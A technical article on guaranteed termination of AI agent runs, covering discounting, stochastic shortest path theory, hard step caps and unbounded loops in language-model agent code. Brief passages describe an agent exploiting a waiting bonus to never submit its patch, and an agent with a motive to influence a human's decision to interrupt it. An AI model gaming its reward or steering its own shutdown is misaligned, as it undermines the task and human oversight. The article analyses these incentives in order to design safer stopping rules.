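# Guaranteed episode termination as a design property for long-running AI agents

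## What it means for an agent's run to be guaranteed to end

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment and takes actions in it. A run, or episode, is one stretch of this activity from start to stop. Some agents have no built-in stopping point. A controller that cools a data centre runs until someone switches it off, and a language model working on a large software project can keep issuing commands as long as someone pays for the computing. Other agents have a timer, step counter or budget that ends the run whatever they do. A run has guaranteed termination if it ends under every rule of behaviour the agent could follow, including foolish or badly trained ones.

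Engineers impose such limits mostly to control costs. AI safety researchers are also interested in them, because an agent with a bounded future may have less reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. How far this holds depends on the kind of ending the agent faces, and the theory of sequential decisions includes several.

### States, actions, policies and reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which underlies reinforcement learning (the training of agents by numerical reward). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the usual form. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A stationary policy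 does not depend on how much time has passed.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair one bug. The task has three states: bug open, patch ready and run over. At each step, the agent can work, wait or submit. Each step of work on an open bug has a one-in-four chance of producing a good patch. Waiting changes nothing. Submitting ends the run and earns 10 points if the patch is ready, and none otherwise. The designers also, unwisely, give the agent one point for each step it waits with a ready patch, because all the tests pass. "Run over" is a termination state, which means that no action leads out of it and the agent gains or loses no more points there. This applies only to the agent's score, since the patch keeps running in other people's software long after the run ends.

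Scoring a policy by adding up its rewards can fail when a run never ends. An agent that works until the patch is ready and then waits forever, collecting a reward of 1 at each step, has an infinite total. An agent that idles for a thousand steps first also has an infinite total, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the prompt agent. The total may also not exist. If the designers gave a point for each repair of the build and deducted a point for each breakage, an agent that alternated between the two would have a running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, which never settles.

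### Three remedies

Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $g^t$, where the discount factor $g$ is a number below one, so one point per step forever is worth $1/(1-g)$, or 100 for $g = 0.99$. Discounting also makes the usual calculation converge on one answer, because each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $g$. But the factor also affects what the agent does. If submitting a ready patch is worth 10 points and waiting forever earns one point per step, the best policy changes from submitting to waiting as $g$ passes 0.9. Dewanto and Gallagher call the factor artificial when nothing in the environment corresponds to it, meaning that it is part of the solution method rather than the problem.

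The average-reward remedy scores a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average is finite if the rewards are bounded, but what happens in any finite stretch of time doesn't affect it. The coding agent that acts promptly and the one that idles for a thousand steps both average one point per step. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when every stationary policy reaches a termination state, they all average zero, so the average cannot rank them.

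If a run actually ends, the sum of its rewards is finite because it has finitely many terms. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train several agents at once on goals with a time limit. They note that the discount factor in such runs can be exactly one and the return will still be finite.

A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the resulting problem types: a task with a fixed number of steps, an "episodic" task that ends on reaching a terminal state, an endless discounted task, and an endless task scored by its average reward. An episodic task must have a terminal state, but the definition doesn't require every policy to reach it. The coding agent's task is episodic in this sense, even though the agent can wait forever.

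### Four strengths of guarantee

From strongest to weakest, a designer might be able to promise any of these:

1. A hard cap. No run lasts longer than $H$ steps, under any policy and with any luck.
2. A bound on expected length. The mean length of a run is at most $L$ steps, with one $L$ for all policies.
3. Every stationary policy ends with probability one.
4. The best policy ends. Others may not.

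Adalat and colleagues build a hard cap on run length into the stopping rule, which depends only on the current state and the elapsed time. The rule may stop a run early, and it must stop any run that reaches step $H$, whatever the state and whatever the agents have learned.

Mathematicians call a decision process "absorbing" when its expected length is bounded. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) uses a definition in which the process has a zero-reward state that it never leaves once entered, and a single constant $L$ limits the expected time to reach that state under all policies. To verify the bound, it is enough to check the stationary policies that never randomise. The bound makes very long runs rare, since the chance of passing $n$ steps is at most $L/(n+1)$. With $L = 100$, fewer than one run in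 a hundred passes 10,000 steps.

A bound on the mean length of a run still does not cap the length of individual runs, and Feinberg and Piunovskiy give an example in which some runs are far longer than the mean. At stage $i$ the agent can continue, which ends the run with probability one half and otherwise leads to stage $i+1$, or it can choose to stop, which takes $2^i$ further steps. A policy that continues to stage 20 and then stops reaches that stage about once in a million runs, and each of those runs then lasts about a million more steps. The chance of reaching a stage halves each time the delay doubles, so the mean length never exceeds three steps. For this reason the theory has a stricter class that excludes this example, the "uniformly absorbing" processes of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, for which the expected time remaining after step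 $n$ must shrink to zero uniformly over all policies as $n$ grows.

If the model has finitely many states and actions and every stationary policy ends the run with probability one, then the expected length is bounded. There are finitely many stationary policies that never randomise, each has a finite mean length, and the largest of these means can serve as the bound $L$. A stationary policy that is sure to end the run from every state is usually called *proper*, and *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) describes the case where all policies are proper as particularly favourable.

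With infinitely many states, these guarantees are no longer equivalent. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) studies this for programs with both coin tosses and open choices, which an outside "scheduler" makes much as a policy would. A symmetric random walk that halts on reaching zero does so with probability one, yet its expected running time is infinite. The paper also describes a game in which a monster may gamble before each reply. Each gamble kills the monster with probability one half and otherwise quadruples the number of heads it can regrow. Planning one more gamble therefore halves the chance of survival but quadruples the work that follows, which doubles the game's expected length. That length is finite for every scheduler, but no single bound holds for all of them.

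A guarantee that only the best policy ends is much weaker. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016) gives a typical result that, under its assumptions, only proper policies can be optimal and an optimal proper policy exists. The coding agent's designers could get this guarantee by removing the waiting bonus and subtracting a point per step. Waiting forever would then lose an unlimited number of points, so the best policy would submit. But an agent that had learned its task badly could still wait forever, so termination would depend on the reward and the agent's competence and would not be guaranteed.

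### A discount factor is a random end

Discounting and ending look like rival remedies, but one can rewrite discounting as an end of a particular kind. Suppose a power cut strikes the coding agent after each step with probability $1-g$, whatever the agent is doing. Step 0 is certain to happen, step 1 happens with probability $g$, and step $t$ with probability $g^t$. Write $r_t$ for the expected reward at step $t$ if the run gets that far. The expected total is each step's reward times the chance that the step takes place:

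$$r_0 + g\,r_1 + g^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t r_t .$$

This is the discounted sum, so an agent that maximises discounted reward in an endless run has the same best policies as one that maximises undiscounted total reward under random power cuts. Feinberg and Piunovskiy make the conversion state by state, multiplying every existing transition probability by the discount factor and assigning the remaining $1-g$ to the termination state. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly classifies discounting under finite-horizon processes and calls it a mistake to view it as infinite-horizon, as is common.

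For a discount factor of $g = 0.99$, the mean run length is $1/(1-g) = 100$ steps. Half of all runs end by step 69, and about 0.7% ($0.99^{500}$) pass 500 steps. A discount factor therefore corresponds to a bound on the expected length of a run, but not to a hard cap.

The conversion can also go the other way. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities*, show that if the expected run length from every state is at most $K$ under every stationary policy, then (given some continuity conditions) one can turn the undiscounted problem into a discounted one with factor $(K-1)/K$. For $K = 100$ that is again 0.99. This conversion rescales the costs and transition probabilities according to how long a run from each state could be expected to last.

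Other distributions of run length give other discounts. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) weights step $h$ by the probability that the run lasts at least $h$ steps, and requires a finite mean length. Under that rule, a hard cap is also a discount, with weight one up to the cap and zero after it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses one definition for both cases.

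The stopping rate may also be constant but unknown. For one standard form of uncertainty about the rate, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a weight at time $t$ of $1/(1+t/\beta)^{\alpha}$, a hyperbolic curve that falls much more slowly than $g^t$ in the long run. Each step survived is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected remaining time grows as the run goes on. At $\alpha = 1$ the run still ends with probability one, but its mean length is infinite.

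### Why time left belongs in the state

If a power cut ends the run with probability $1 - g$ at each step, the expected number of remaining steps stays the same however long the run has lasted. At $g = 0.99$, it is 100 at the start and still 100 after 400 steps. Under a cap of 500 steps, the number remaining falls with each step, to 100 after 400 steps and one after 499.

Suppose the coding agent has a patch ready, and its run can end in one of two ways with the same mean length. With a 1% chance of a power cut at each step, waiting forever is worth 100 points and submitting is worth 10. The agent's situation never changes, so the best policy never submits. With a cap of exactly 100 steps, the best policy waits 99 times and submits on the last step, for 109 points. No stationary policy on the original three states can do this, because the agent should wait when the patch is ready at step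 3 but submit when it is ready at step 100. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate this with basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

This can be fixed by including the elapsed time in the state. In Adalat and colleagues' version, each state records the environment, progress towards each goal and the elapsed time, so a policy can depend on how many steps remain. This makes the problem bigger (with a cap of 500 steps, the coding agent's three states become 1,503), but the standard theory applies again. The endpoint has to be fixed. If an agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, its horizon moves forward with every step and the end never gets closer.

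### Hutter on fixed lifetimes

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) covers both the case for a fixed lifetime and the difficulties with it. The paper defines AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward in an unknown environment. Hutter assumes a finite lifetime of $m$ steps throughout, to avoid "various technical and philosophical problems". If $m$ is known, maximising the sum of rewards up to step $m$ is correct. But $m$ is usually unknown, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on the quality of its output.

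Hutter finds the alternatives no less arbitrary. A discount factor $g$ introduces its own time scale of $1/(1-g)$ steps, which someone has to choose. A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age avoids a preset scale and resembles how people plan, since at age $k$ they rarely plan more than $k$ years ahead. But such a horizon limits the agent's foresight from the start.

Removing the limit can be worse, as Hutter shows with a worker who earns $l$ days of holiday for $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work. Only holidays carry reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should postpone its holiday, and in the limit it works forever and earns no reward. Alternating two days of work with four days off would have earned an average of two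 thirds of a point per day. A fixed lifetime prevents endless postponement because eventually too few days remain to justify more work. Hutter leaves open whether the exact lifetime matters much once it is large, or whether the choice is central to planning in any AI system.

### Four events that all look like "the end"

An agent that finishes its task ends the run by its own action, as when the coding agent submits. A designer who rewards submission is therefore rewarding the agent for stopping, and discounting can unintentionally add to that reward. Adalat and colleagues work out the effect for runs that give reward only on success. If all runs have the same length, discounting scales every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. But early success counts for more if success ends the run. With a discount factor of $g = 0.99$, a policy that succeeds half the time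 at step 10 scores 0.45, and one that always succeeds at step 100 scores 0.37.

A forced end happens when the counter reaches the cap of 500, and the run stops with the bug still open or the patch unsubmitted. The agent may plan around this stop, as in the 109-point policy, but it gains nothing from the stop itself and cannot change when it happens.

In an early shutdown, a person ends the run before the agent finishes the task or reaches the cap. The timing can depend on what the agent does, in which case the shutdown no longer works like a discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model a passenger who may interrupt a self-driving car. Each uncomfortable manoeuvre adds to a hidden tally, which raises the probability of interruption. The run also has a maximum length $H$. If the tally stays at zero, the chance of interruption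 is constant and acts as an ordinary discount. Otherwise the agent's behaviour affects how long it is likely to keep running, so an agent that maximises reward has a motive to influence the passenger's decision.

The end of a training episode is an event in the training software. The simulator resets, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, and the same agent, slightly altered, begins another episode. A developer can train the coding agent in episodes of 100 steps and then deploy it with no limit, so short training episodes don't guarantee that the deployed run will end.

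## Shortest-path problems in which some policies never stop

The stochastic shortest path problem is the standard model of an agent that can stop but doesn't have to. It is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, no discounting and no time limit. Each action has a cost, and the agent tries to reach a termination state at the lowest expected total cost. On a road map, the states would be junctions, the costs would be distances, and the termination state would be the destination. Costs can be negative, so a reward of 10 points is a cost of −10.

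*An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) traces the problem to a 1962 paper by Eaton and Zadeh about a pursuer who tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. Every step had a cost, so a pursuer who never caught the target would incur an infinite total cost. If some steps have zero or negative cost, finishing may not be the agent's best choice.

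### Conditions under which the best policy finishes

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow costs of both signs and impose two conditions. A stationary policy is improper if it may never end the run, and proper otherwise. At least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. On a road map without randomness, these conditions mean that every junction has a route to the destination and every round trip has positive length. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) states the same conditions in terms of rewards, so every improper policy must have an expected total reward of minus infinity from at least one state.

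What follows from these conditions concerns Bellman's equation, the central equation of sequential decision theory. Write $J(i)$ for the lowest expected cost from state $i$, with $J=0$ at termination. Then

$$J(i) = \min_u \Big[\, g(i,u) + \sum_j p_{ij}(u)\, J(j) \Big],$$

where $g(i,u)$ is the expected cost of action $u$ in state $i$ and $p_{ij}(u)$ is the probability that it leads to state $j$. In words, the cost from a state is the cost of the best action there plus the expected cost from wherever that action leads.

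Take the version of the coding agent in which the designers have removed the waiting bonus and subtract a point per step. Submitting a ready patch costs 1 − 10 = −9, and waiting only adds to the cost, so $J(\text{ready}) = -9$. With the bug open, a step of work costs 1 and produces a patch one time in four. If working is the best choice, then

$$J(\text{open}) = 1 + \tfrac34 J(\text{open}) + \tfrac14(-9),$$

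which gives −5. The agent earns 10 points and spends, on average, four steps on the work and one on submitting. Waiting a step first would bring the cost to −4, and submitting nothing would cost 1, so working is indeed best.

Value iteration solves the equation by putting a guess for $J$ into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. If the first guess is zero everywhere, the estimates for an open bug are 1, −0.5, −1.625 and so on, converging to −5.

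Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that, under their two conditions (plus a continuity requirement if there are infinitely many actions), Bellman's equation has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and some optimal policy is proper. Policy iteration, which evaluates a policy exactly and then switches to better actions, also works if it starts from a proper policy.

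The proof of uniqueness relies on the assumption that every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. Suppose some finite $J$ solves the equation, and let the agent follow the actions that attain the minimum. For any number of steps $k$, $J$ equals the expected cost of the next $k$ steps plus the expected value of $J$ at the state the agent reaches. If this policy were improper, the cost of the $k$ steps would grow without limit from some state while the other terms stayed finite, so the policy must be proper. As $k$ grows, the probability that the agent has finished approaches 1 and the expected value of $J$ at the state it reaches approaches zero, so $J$ is exactly the cost of the policy. Any other solution is likewise the cost of a proper policy. Since each solution is also a lower bound on the cost of every proper policy, all solutions must be equal.

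Some models have no improper policies, so the condition on them holds trivially. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) studies the order in which to teach skills that build on one another. Each attempt to teach a skill takes time and may fail, but the model has no idle action, and every feasible policy finishes in finite expected time.

An agent that is only roughly optimal can still be certain to finish. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) covers problems in which every action, including the last, costs at least $m$. If each of the agent's decisions wastes at most $e$ compared with the best decision at that point, and $e$ is smaller than $m$, the policy terminates with probability one, in at most $V/(m-e)$ expected steps, where $V$ is the optimal cost. With $V=20$, $m=1$ and $e=0.5$, the bound is 40 steps. The restriction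 on $e$ is necessary because an agent that could finish now but waits forever, at a cost of $m$ per step, wastes exactly $m$ each time.

### One state and two choices

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, examine what happens when never finishing has a finite cost. Their simplest example has a single state besides termination. The agent can wait, which costs $a$ and changes nothing, or finish, which costs $b$. Bellman's equation is

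$$J = \min\{a + J,\; b\}.$$

If $a$ is positive, waiting forever costs infinitely much, the classical conditions hold, and the only solution is $J=b$.

If $a$ is zero, the equation becomes $J=\min\{J,b\}$, and every $J \le b$ solves it. Suppose finishing costs 10. Waiting forever costs nothing, so the true optimum is 0. Value iteration that starts at 50 moves to 10 and stays there. If it starts at 7 or −3, it stays where it started. It gives the right answer only if it starts at 0. Policy iteration can also get stuck on the policy of finishing, because waiting one step and then finishing also costs 10.

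Now suppose finishing earns 10 points, so that $b=-10$ and finishing is the best policy. The equation still has false solutions. A guess of −50 satisfies it because the agent loses nothing by postponing the imaginary reward, but no policy can earn 50 points. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis discuss a case of this kind because it includes optimal stopping problems, in which the agent receives a reward or penalty only when it stops. An agent that never stops gets zero, which is worse than stopping but not infinitely bad, so the classical theorem doesn't apply.

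If $a$ is negative, each wait lowers the total cost, so never finishing is optimal, with a cost of minus infinity. No finite number solves the equation, and the value iteration estimates fall forever. The coding agent with its waiting bonus was in this position once it had a patch ready, with $a=-1$ and $b=-10$.

Bertsekas and Yu also give an example in which the optimal cost is finite but doesn't satisfy Bellman's equation. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two endless loops, each three steps long. One loop has costs of 1, −2 and 1, so its running total repeats 1, −1, 0. The other has the opposite costs, so its running total repeats −1, 1, 0. Neither total settles, so Bertsekas and Yu score each loop by the highest value its total keeps returning to, which is 1 in both cases. Bellman's equation therefore gives a cost of 1 for the state before the toss. But the two loops cancel on average,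 so the expected running total, calculated before the toss, is 0 at every step, and the same scoring rule gives a cost of 0. Adding an exit that costs more than 2 makes a proper policy available but doesn't change these results. The failure requires both chance and costs of both signs.

### A small charge per step

Bertsekas and Yu add a small cost $\delta$ to every step before termination, assuming that a proper policy exists and that the optimal cost is finite. Every improper policy then has infinite cost from some state, so the classical theorem applies again. The cost of a proper policy rises only by $\delta$ times its expected length, so as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the cost of the best proper policy. In the example with free waiting and $b=10$, setting $\delta=0.01$ gives the unique solution 10.01.

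This answer differs from the true optimum of 0, which the agent gets by never finishing. Designers who want the task done will usually prefer this answer to the true optimum. For problems without negative costs, Bertsekas and Yu also show how to compute the true optimum. If the agent can avoid all further cost from a state, they merge that state into the termination state, so an agent that idles at zero cost counts as having stopped.

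The charge also helps when an agent has to learn the costs and probabilities by trial and error. *Stochastic Shortest Path* (2021) raises every cost below a small threshold to that threshold, which makes the best policy proper, and then lets the threshold go to zero.

A small penalty per step doesn't help if waiting earns a point per step, since the penalty would have to exceed the point. Guillot and Stauffer (2017) show in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* that a best proper policy exists if the agent can reach termination from every state and there is no "transition cycle" of negative cost, meaning a steady pattern of activity, such as this waiting, that the agent could keep up forever for a net gain. Linear programming can check for such cycles in polynomial time, so designers with a complete model of the task could find out in advance whether an agent would gain by never finishing.

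### Adding a hard cap

Now allow the one-state agent at most $H$ steps. If it hasn't finished by then, the run ends anyway, at a further cost $c$. Write $V_h$ for the lowest cost with $h$ steps left. Then

$$V_0 = c, \qquad V_h = \min\{a + V_{h-1},\; b\}.$$

Each value determines the next, so there is exactly one solution, and it is always finite. The agent can wait for $k$ steps (at most $H-1$) and then finish, at a cost of $ka+b$, or it can wait all $H$ steps, at a cost of $Ha+c$. Ignoring ties, the best policies are as follows.

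| Cost of waiting | Best policy without a cap | Best policy with a cap of $H$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| $a>0$ | Finish at once | Finish at once if $b < Ha + c$, otherwise run out the clock |
| $a=0$ | Finish if $b<0$, otherwise wait forever | Finish at any step if $b<c$, otherwise run out the clock |
| $a<0$ | Wait forever | Wait $H-1$ steps, then finish if $b<a+c$, otherwise run out the clock |

The recursion is $H$ rounds of value iteration from a starting guess of $c$. Guillot and Stauffer describe value iteration in general as approximating an endless problem by longer and longer finite ones. The starting guess therefore implicitly sets the value of a forced end. When waiting is free, value iteration gives the smaller of $b$ and $c$ however many rounds it runs, which produces the interval of false solutions.

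When waiting has a cost, the cost of a forced end stops mattering once the cap is long enough, but a short cap can lead the agent to wait instead of finishing. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step, finishing costs 200 and a forced end costs nothing. Without a cap, the agent finishes. With a cap of 100 steps, it waits for the forced end, because that costs only 100. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) warns that discounting can have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever costs 100 in this example, so the agent never finishes. This discount factor is equivalent to a 1% chance, at each step, of a forced end that costs nothing.

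When waiting earns points, the agent uses all the time it has, and the cost $c$ affects only what it does on the last step. With a cap of 100 steps and $c=0$, the coding agent follows the 109-point policy described earlier. If the software instead submits any ready patch when time runs out, $c=-10$, and the agent earns 110 points by never submitting. The cap ends the run in both cases, but it doesn't make the agent do the task. Designers can also use $c$ to penalize whatever an interrupted run leaves behind, such as a half-converted database.

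*Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) uses such a penalty in a learning algorithm. The algorithm plans in intervals of $H$ steps and adds a terminal cost if the agent hasn't reached the goal when the interval ends. Without this cost, reaching the goal within the interval might not be optimal. The terminal cost is eight times an upper bound on the optimal cost from any state. If the agent doesn't reach the goal, a new interval begins from its current state. The cap applies only to the planning, and the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal.

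For problems in which some states have infinite optimal cost, Bertsekas and Yu add an action that stops the run from any state at a high cost $c$. This keeps the optimal cost finite but doesn't guarantee that the run ends, because the agent can choose not to take that action.

### The blackmailer's problem

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy even if every stationary policy ends the run. The standard example is the blackmailer's problem, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* (2015). In each round, the blackmailer demands and collects an amount $u$, where $0 < u \le 1$. The victim then stops complying with probability $u^2$, which ends the run.

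If the blackmailer demands the same amount $u$ every round, the expected take $W$ satisfies $W = u + (1-u^2)W$, so $W = 1/u$, and the expected number of rounds is $1/u^2$. A demand of 0.1 brings in 10 on average over an expected 100 rounds, and a demand of 0.01 brings in 100 over an expected 10,000. Every stationary policy ends with probability one, but a smaller demand always has a higher expected take, and a demand of zero is not allowed.

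A policy that changes over time can keep a run from ever ending. In the lecture's example, the blackmailer demands $\gamma$, $\gamma/2$, $\gamma/3$ and so on, with $\gamma$ below one half. The demands add up to infinity, but the chances of refusal shrink much faster. For $\gamma = 1/4$ they are 1/16, 1/64, 1/144 and so on, so the victim has about a 90% chance of never refusing. In a problem with infinitely many actions, a proof that all stationary policies end the run therefore does not cover an agent whose behaviour depends on elapsed time.

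With a cap of $H$ rounds and a free forced end, a best policy exists. Write $W_h$ for the best expected take with $h$ rounds left. In the last round the blackmailer has nothing to lose and demands 1, so $W_1=1$. Before that, the best demand maximises $u+(1-u^2)W_{h-1}$, which gives

$$u = \frac{1}{2W_{h-1}}, \qquad W_h = W_{h-1} + \frac{1}{4W_{h-1}}.$$

The values are 1, 1.25, 1.45, 1.62 and so on. Squaring the recursion shows that $W_h^2$ grows by slightly more than one half per round, so $W_H$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{H/2}$. With a cap of 100 rounds, $W_H$ is about 7.1, and the demands start at about 0.07 and rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 1 in the last three rounds.

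Discounting also produces a best policy, but a different one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected time left never changes, so the best demand is about 0.1 in every round, and the expected take is about 5.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a variant in which the chance of stopping is $u$ instead of $u^2$. Every stationary policy then collects a total of exactly 1 on average, but every number above 1 also solves Bellman's equation. An agent that demands almost nothing is very unlikely to stop at that step, so it gives up almost none of an imaginary future gain. The equation therefore allows such a gain, much as it did when waiting carried no penalty.

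### When every stationary policy ends

If the actions are finite in number and all stationary policies are proper, the theory is as simple as it is with discounting. The MIT lecture gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the worst-case expected length of a run from state $i$, under whichever policy drags it out longest, and let $N$ be the largest of these numbers. Any action uses up one step, so for every action $u$,

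$$\sum_j p_{ij}(u)\, v_j \;\le\; v_i - 1 \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac1N\Big) v_i .$$

Suppose a guess for $J$ is wrong by at most $e\,v_j$ at each state $j$. One round of value iteration adds known costs to averages of the guess, so the new error at state $i$ is at most $e(1-1/N)v_i$. Each round therefore multiplies the error, measured relative to $v$, by at most $1-1/N$, which makes value iteration a contraction. For $N=100$ this factor is 0.99, equivalent to a discount factor $g$ of 0.99, so $N$ corresponds to $1/(1-g)$. Feinberg and Huang get the same factor when they convert undiscounted problems into discounted ones.

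Hansen uses the same correspondence to bound errors. If one more round of value iteration would change no estimate by more than 0.1, and $N=100$, then every estimate is within 10 of the truth. To find $N$, one can solve the same problem with the costs replaced by a reward of one point per step, which makes the longest-lasting policy the best. $N$ is finite exactly when all policies are proper. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, point to a procedure that checks this in strongly polynomial time, which means roughly that the number of operations depends on the number of states and actions and not on the size of the numbers in the problem.

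If some policies are improper, value iteration still converges under the classical conditions, but it may be slow. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with an agent that incurs a penalty of 1 each time it waits and 2 when it finishes. If the initial estimate of the minimum total penalty is −1,000, it rises by one per round and takes 1,002 rounds to reach the correct value of 2. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) accordingly notes that the 1991 conditions may not be enough to prove convergence rates, for which researchers commonly assume that all stationary policies are proper.

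Hansen considers that assumption often unrealistic, and it fails in any task where the agent can idle forever. A hard cap of $H$ steps makes it true once the state includes the time left, because every policy then ends within $H$ steps and $N$ is at most $H$. Without a cap, Hansen obtains error bounds for problems with positive costs by starting value iteration from the costs of a proper policy. The policy that looks best in each later round is then also proper. Its expected cost is at most the current estimate, so its expected length is at most that estimate divided by the smallest step cost.

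### Infinitely many states

*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) extends the theory to infinitely many states with nonnegative costs. With infinitely many states, the expected length of a run can be finite from every state yet have no single bound that holds for all of them. For example, a countdown from $x$ to zero always ends, but it takes $x$ steps, and $x$ can be any whole number. Bertsekas calls a policy "uniformly proper" if one bound on expected length holds for all the states from which a proper policy has finite cost.

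If such a policy exists and the cost per step is bounded, the optimal cost is the smallest bounded solution of Bellman's equation, and the best cost among proper policies is the largest bounded solution. In the one-state example with free waiting and $b=10$, these two costs are 0 and 10. Value iteration may converge to either, depending on its starting values.

Bellman's equation can also have unbounded solutions, even when the agent has only one policy and that policy ends the run quickly. In a special case of Bertsekas's example, each step ends the run with probability one half and otherwise doubles the state $x$. The expected length is two steps from every state. Every step has zero cost, so the true cost is zero, but $J(x)=x$ also satisfies Bellman's equation because half of $2x$ is $x$.

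A hard cap removes this false solution if a forced end carries no penalty, because the calculation then starts from zero and stays there. But suppose a forced end in state $x$ carries a penalty of $x$ points, perhaps because the agent leaves $x$ files locked. A run that starts in state $x$ reaches a cap of $H$ steps with probability $1/2^H$, by which time the state has grown to $2^H x$. The expected penalty is therefore $x$ for every value of $H$, so raising the cap from 10 steps to 1,000 makes forced ends far rarer without reducing the expected penalty.

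## Agent programs that are proved to halt

A language-model agent is a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a task and the history so far, and the model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, the program runs the tool, adds the text and the tool's output to the history, and sends the history back to the model. The loop usually ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call, or calls a special tool that means "finished".

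Nothing in such a program ensures that the model will ever produce that output. A model that never does so follows an improper policy, in shortest-path terms. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. In one version, the loop could end early only if the critic's reply began with "APPROVED", and otherwise ended after six rounds. On 60 test questions, this version averaged 6.0 rounds and saved no tokens compared with always running six. The cap ended every run, though both roles used a small model and a stronger critic might have approved sooner.

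### Loops with no effective bound

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call the resulting failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective termination condition.

Their main example is a function in the software project bisheng that handles requests to models from the company Moonshot. The function keeps calling the model as long as the "finish reason" field in the model's reply is empty or indicates a tool request. When the reply contains a web search request, the function adds the reply and a tool message to the history, then calls the model again. A `break` statement in the code exits only an inner loop over the tool calls in one reply. The outer loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and the function limits neither the number of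 calls nor the time.

Each pass also makes the history longer, so later calls tend to cost more. Something would probably stop the loop eventually, such as a full context window or an empty account. But the developers set no limit, and a user could submit a document written to keep the model searching.

To find such loops, Hou and colleagues built an analyser that reads a project's source code without running it. It draws a graph of the project's model calls, tool calls, history updates and loop conditions. The graph includes connections that the source code doesn't show directly, as when a developer registers a tool in one file and an agent framework calls it later. The analyser then searches the graph for cycles that an agent can reach and that contain a costly call or a growing history. For each cycle, it identifies what controls whether the cycle continues and checks whether some limit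 covers the whole cycle. It records exits that depend on the model's output, but doesn't count them as limits.

A turn limit doesn't guarantee that a program halts if the limit is in the wrong place. Suppose the coding agent has a cap of 20 turns, and an outer loop reruns it until a second model approves the patch. Every run ends, but the outer loop can start new runs forever. Popular frameworks such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK provide turn limits, but developers sometimes omit them, disable them or put them outside the path that repeats.

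The analyser examined 6,549 Python repositories and found 340 candidate loops. A language model filtered these to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In one retry loop, a planner calls a model until it returns a correctly formatted plan, so the loop continues for as long as the plans are malformed.

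The other six reports were false alarms, in which a bound existed but was hard to see, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations. The analyser also missed at least seven real failures, which the reviewers found by checking reports from two other methods. The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the total, but this does not estimate how common the problem is, because nobody checked the thousands of projects without reports. The reviewers counted a failure as "confirmed" if they found a repeating path with no firm bound, even if they had not seen an agent run without stopping.

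### The proof for a step cap

A counter outside the model's control solves the basic problem. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves this in a small formal language for agent programs, an extension of the lambda calculus. Write $F_n(v)$ for running the loop with at most $n$ steps left, starting from history $v$. The language has two rules for this:

- With $n=0$, the loop stops and returns $v$ unchanged.
- With $n>0$, the program carries out one step, which may end the loop or continue it by calling $F_{n-1}$ on the updated history.

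Induction on $n$ shows that $F_n$ takes at most $n$ steps. $F_0$ takes no steps. Suppose that $F_{n-1}$ takes at most $n-1$ steps. Then $F_n$ takes one step and may continue with $F_{n-1}$, for a total of at most $1+(n-1)=n$ steps. The proof does not depend on what the model outputs, so the bound holds for any model, however badly trained.

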